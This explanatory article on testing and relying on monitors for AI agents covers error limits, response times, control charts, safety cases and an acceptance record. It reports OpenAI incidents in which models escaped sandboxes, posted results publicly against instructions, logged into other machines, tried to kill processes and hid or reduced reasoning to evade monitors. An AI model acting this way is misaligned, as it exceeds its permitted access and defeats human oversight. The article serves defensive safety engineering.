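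OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that by late October it covered all internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. It also covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most workloads for somewhat weaker models. That could still leave many workloads unmonitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted in August that the company had not said what share of its total compute it monitored.

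A monitor can also run on a session without returning a usable score. In Leong's test, three reasoning models used up a 16-token limit before answering. If software turns blank replies into a low default score, the operator's records will look as if the monitor had rated every session harmless.

Attack prompts in that test needed a higher limit than simple harmless ones, so the operator should check for blank replies on both.

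Leong recommends treating blank replies as failures of the monitor. Pausing every session with a blank reply would be safe, but if 1% of the example service's monitored sessions had one, this would interrupt about 9,800 sessions a month, far above the allowance of 1,000 false alarms. The operator could instead score those sessions again with a higher limit. If that worked for 95% of them, about 490 a month would remain, or about half the allowance.

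### Responding in time

OpenAI's August system runs probes at every token and passes suspicious activity to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, though this varies considerably between workloads.

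Detection within an hour may be fast enough for some failures. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity with its new monitors running, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. In the original incident, the agents didn't breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours later. In September, when a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

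The September case is stronger evidence than the replay, because the monitors caught it live. The replay tested them on one known incident, after OpenAI had expanded them in response to it. Diario TI notes that nobody had published an independent validation.

Other failures leave no time for review. An agent on the example service could delete a customer's table in a second, so only an automatic block before the command runs would prevent it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a control system at OpenAI that can halt a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order, but someone or something has to give that order first.

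The interval between checks adds to the delay. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI checks its most sensitive training runs and internal Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work, and it is moving to checks at most 30 minutes apart. If the check, the alert and the staff's review each took 30 minutes, an agent could continue for about an hour and a half.

Staffing matters too. If the example service's reviewers work 40 hours a week, about three quarters of flags will arrive when nobody is on duty. Pausing flagged sessions automatically stops them from continuing before anyone reviews them, but a harmless session flagged on Friday evening may then have to wait until Monday.

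### OpenAI's July decision

In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had restored employees' access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had paused access after failures such as the split access token. In another case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly on GitHub.

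To test its new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It gave three examples:

- The model started a second coding session with a risky setting that the task didn't require.
- It logged in to other machines belonging to its user without good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to log in to machines belonging to other employees.
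- It issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on a machine, but the command timed out.

OpenAI doesn't explain these ratings. If the last case was rated minor only because the command timed out, the same action could do serious damage next time. An acceptance test should rate the severity of both what the agent attempted and what happened.

OpenAI did not publish the number of environments or misaligned actions, the share of actions that the safeguards caught, or the false-alarm rate. It also did not report a limit set before the test. Without these numbers, outsiders can't calculate a bound on the miss rate. Even if the replays had contained 20 serious actions and the safeguards had caught all of them, the upper bound would still be about 14%.

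The replays have two further weaknesses. OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same misaligned action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction, so a replay without an alarm may not have contained a failure. The company had also used observed failures to develop new evaluations and improve the model, so similar failures are a poor substitute for an unseen test set.

OpenAI observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it began to restore access. But it had said in March that it couldn't yet confidently measure false negatives on real traffic, so it may have missed some. It also continued tuning the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. If this included raising a threshold, OpenAI needed to retest the monitor for misses.

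The evidence shows that the new safeguards performed better on known failures. That is a reasonable basis for letting a small group use the model under close supervision, as OpenAI did, but not for claiming a particular miss rate or expanding access widely.

In *openai shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it was a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular system even though this hurt its own research. Thezvi thinks that repeatedly patching the latest problem creates a "time bomb". The replays can't settle this disagreement, because they contain only problems that OpenAI had already found.

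Agents that only employees can use can still harm people outside the company. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such incidents to a new aircraft crashing on bystanders during a test flight. An operator that limits a trial therefore has to restrict what the agents can reach as well as who can use them.

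### Four possible decisions

Relying on a monitor means permitting something because the monitor is running, such as letting agents change data without approval. The operator can choose how much to permit:

- **Accept.** The monitor meets both error limits, and coverage and response are good enough for the intended use.
- **Accept for limited traffic.** The monitor meets the limits only for some slices, so agents elsewhere lose risky permissions. Software must be able to recognise the permitted slices before the agent acts. It can check the customer or the available tools, but not whether the user has good intentions.
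- **Use as one layer.** The monitor isn't good enough alone but may be with other safeguards. If it fails to stop 15 failures a month, and an approval rule stops 70% of those, 4.5 remain.
- **Reject.** The operator gives agents no additional permissions because of the monitor. It can still use the monitor to help reviewers find failures.

The calculation for layers assumes that the approval rule stops 70% of the failures that get past the monitor. Users who approve every request without reading it would stop almost none. The operator therefore has to test the layers together.

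OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a layered approach in which the importance of each layer changes by stage. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Once the model gains broader access in deployment, its alignment and system-level controls matter more. A monitor that is adequate in a closed training environment may therefore be inadequate when the same model can reach customers' data.

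### Responding to chart signals

Charts protect users only if someone acts on their signals. The operator should choose the response in advance, when there is less pressure to explain a signal away:

| Signal | First check | Until the cause is clear |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | Label a sample of the new sessions | Require approval for risky actions in those sessions |
| Changed scores | Look for a new model, monitor or software version, then replay stored cases | Audit more unflagged sessions |
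| Surge in flags | Review a random sample of the new flags | Add reviewers and leave the threshold alone |
| Fewer confirmed failures | Check whether the monitor still catches seeded cases | Audit more unflagged sessions |
| More seeded cases missed | Check for lost sessions and blank scores, then for a misplaced threshold | Suspend risky permissions |
| A miss found in an audit | Get a second review, then search for similar sessions | Add similar failures to the seeded cases |
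| More disagreement between monitors | Review cases that only one monitor flagged | Pause a session if either monitor flags it |
| Fewer valid scores | Look for longer sessions or a changed output limit | Score blank cases again and pause any that stay blank |

A quick change is most tempting when flags surge. Raising the threshold would clear the reviewers' queue but invalidate the miss test. If the agents really had begun to fail more often, it would also let more failures through.

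Each response needs a deadline and a person with the authority to carry it out. The operator can copy the default in OpenAI's alert process, under which agents lose risky permissions unless staff find a harmless explanation in time. The Tribune reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days in September after its agent reached the internet. If OpenAI had stopped only the affected run, agents in other runs could still have exploited similar weaknesses.

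### What voids a result

The acceptance test applies to one combination of agents, monitor and traffic. These events make its result unsafe to use until the operator has retested the affected part:

| Event | Why the old result may not hold | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned agents' model | It may write, reason and fail differently | Both error rates, on its own sessions |
| New monitor or threshold | The same session may receive a different verdict | Both error rates for a new monitor, misses for a higher threshold, false alarms for a lower one |
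| New prompt for the agents or monitor | Agents may act differently, or the monitor may flag more or less readily | Both error rates |
| New tool | Agents can fail in new ways | Failures and harmless sessions that involve the tool |
| Longer context | A short failure may get lost, or the monitor may return no score | Long sessions, including the share with valid scores |
| New customers, languages or attacks | The old test may not include similar sessions | The new slice and the overall average |
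| Serious incident | The test may not have included that kind of failure | New failures of the same kind |

The record should also have an expiry date, because gradual changes may never trigger an alert on a chart. Similarly, under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, when the company accepts the risks of a whole model, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold.

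GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows why a new model requires new test cases. Financial Express's *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI ran more than 13,000 tasks to measure how well the model could control its written reasoning. When its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra altered it as instructed 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models did so much less often, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%.

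GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote substantially less reasoning when told that a monitor would read it. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls, with no written reasoning. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

Suppose the example service had accepted a monitor that reads agents' reasoning after testing it on sessions from GPT-5.6 Sol. Rerunning the monitor on those sessions would give the same result, because Astra wrote none of them. To retest the monitor, the operator would need failures by Astra, including some with little or no reasoning. It could also remove the reasoning from Astra's other sessions to see how much the monitor's recall depends on reasoning.

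More encouragingly, Astra produced about half as many higher-severity misalignment flags as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks described in the same report. Astra may have behaved better, but if the flags came partly from reading its reasoning, the monitor may also have missed more misalignment. OpenAI said that Astra couldn't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Monitoring its reasoning was therefore still useful, but the old miss rate no longer applied.

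In November, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, which makes manufactured tests less reliable evidence of how it behaves in use. An operator that adopted both versions would have had to retest its monitor twice in about three months.

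### Planning changes in advance

If every change requires a new decision, the operator may put off useful improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration can reduce this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

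The example service could let its developers retrain the monitor on newly discovered failures if the new version passes both acceptance tests on unseen cases. Each miss test uses 124 positives and the service has 100 failures a month, so quarterly updates would be more realistic than monthly ones. The plan would also have to limit the total risk from repeated attempts.

Other changes should stay outside the plan. A tool that lets agents delete data creates a new danger, so the operator has to decide whether to allow the tool before considering how well the monitor detects its misuse. A change plan also can't authorise changes in attackers' behaviour, so the operator still has to use the charts and expiry conditions to deal with those.

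### Fixed limits, process control and safety cases

People disagree about what should justify relying on a monitor. One answer is a fixed limit, because everyone knows it before the test, an outsider can check the result, and a team that has invested heavily in a product can't easily reinterpret a failure. Common limits can also keep a cautious company from losing ground to its competitors. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on AI capabilities, the first of which would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. The company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

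OpenAI suggests setting common benchmarks partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could help developers agree on which models need stronger monitoring, but it doesn't measure how many failures a monitor misses. Developers would also need a shared test of monitors, and any fixed test can become outdated or omit important failures. A monitor with excellent recall would pass a limit on misses even if it ran on only half of the traffic.

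Continuous process control gives more weight to how a monitor performs in service. OpenAI makes the best argument for it in its July account, where it says that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. Careful, limited deployment revealed failures that its earlier tests had missed. But this approach finds a failure only after it has harmed someone or nearly done so. Control charts also react slowly to rare misses, and detecting an irreversible failure afterwards doesn't make it acceptable. Process control is therefore worth using to keep checking an accepted monitor, but it is a poor reason to give an untested one control over dangerous actions.

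A safety case sets out why a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step of the argument. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the approach in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why an AI system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

For the example service, the main claim might be that on average at most 5 serious unauthorised actions a month go undetected. This depends on several smaller claims:

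- Agents fail in about 100 sessions a month.
- The monitor receives every session in which agents can change data.
- It returns a valid score for nearly all of them.
- It misses few of the failures in the test.
- Those test failures resemble live ones.
- Nothing important has changed since the test.

The acceptance test provides direct evidence for only the fourth claim. Evidence for the others has to come from session logs, audits, incident reports and knowledge of how the service works. A safety case is useful because it prompts readers to ask about all of the claims. The claim that test failures resemble live failures probably has the weakest support, and a report of "1 miss in 124" would leave it out.

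*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) agrees that safety cases can be useful for advanced AI but criticises how researchers have adapted them. It cites one framework that offers evidence for a claim about cyberattacks without an argument connecting the two. An operator would make the same mistake by citing a test score as proof of safety without explaining why the test represents live traffic.

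Their main objection is that these safety cases focus too much on the decision to deploy. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. A good safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. In the example service, the operator would first ask whether agents need permission to delete data. If they don't, removing that permission is better than trying to detect every misuse. If they do, the operator reduces the risk, records what remains and names a person responsible for accepting it.

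A safety case can also become what the safety profession calls "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. This answers the objection when the method is followed properly, but a company that writes and judges its own case still has an incentive to stop looking for evidence once the argument seems convincing.

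OpenAI's September guidelines show how far practice was from the ideal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledging that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines call for live monitoring with high recall, tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and alerts that can automatically pause a run. They cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

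By mid-November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. That is closer to what Feakins and colleagues recommend. The value of the reviews depends on whether they can stop a release the company wants. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which suggests that the reviews can sometimes do this.

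Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety-case arguments into rigid standards, because a safe design depends on its context. But flexibility is dangerous after a failed test, when a team can always look for another argument for the monitor. The example service should therefore use fixed limits inside its safety case. The wider argument can be grounds for rejecting a monitor that passed its tests, but not for accepting one that failed. Process control then determines how long the operator may keep relying on the result.

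### An acceptance record

The operator can put the decision on one page, so that the staff who respond to alerts know what the monitor may and may not do. For the example service, the record might be:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Accept for actions the operator can reverse. All others, such as deleting data, also need a user's approval. |
| Expected traffic | 1,000,000 sessions a month, about 100 with a serious unauthorised action |
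| Scope | Five tested languages, four listed tools and sessions of up to 200 steps. Agents in other sessions can only read data. |
| Versions | The agents' model and prompt, and the monitor's version, instruction, threshold and output limit, all as tested |
| Limits | Miss at most 5% of failures and flag at most 0.1% of harmless sessions, each at 95% confidence |
| Miss test | 124 unseen failures, at most 2 misses allowed. Result: 1 miss, upper bound 3.8%. |
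| False-alarm test | 10,000 harmless live sessions, at most 4 flags allowed. Result: 3 flags, upper bound 0.08%. |
| Unscored sessions | Count as misses in the test. In service, score them again and pause them if that fails. |
| Response | Pause flagged sessions automatically. In the test, the pause came too late for 11 of the 123 flagged failures, so 12 of 124 went unstopped. |
| Weakest assumption | Most of the test failures were manufactured and may be easier to detect than live ones. |
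| Checks in service | 20 new seeded cases a day, an audit of 10,000 unflagged sessions a month, and a daily count of valid scores |
| Suspension | If the seeded-case chart signals and staff can't find a harmless cause within a day, agents lose permission to change data. |
| Expiry | After six months, or earlier if the model, monitor, prompts, tools, context length or traffic changes, or a serious incident occurs |
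| Permitted change | Retraining the monitor, at most once a quarter, if the new version passes both tests on unseen cases within the agreed total risk |
| Responsible person | The head of the agent service, who accepts the remaining risk and can withdraw the decision at any time |
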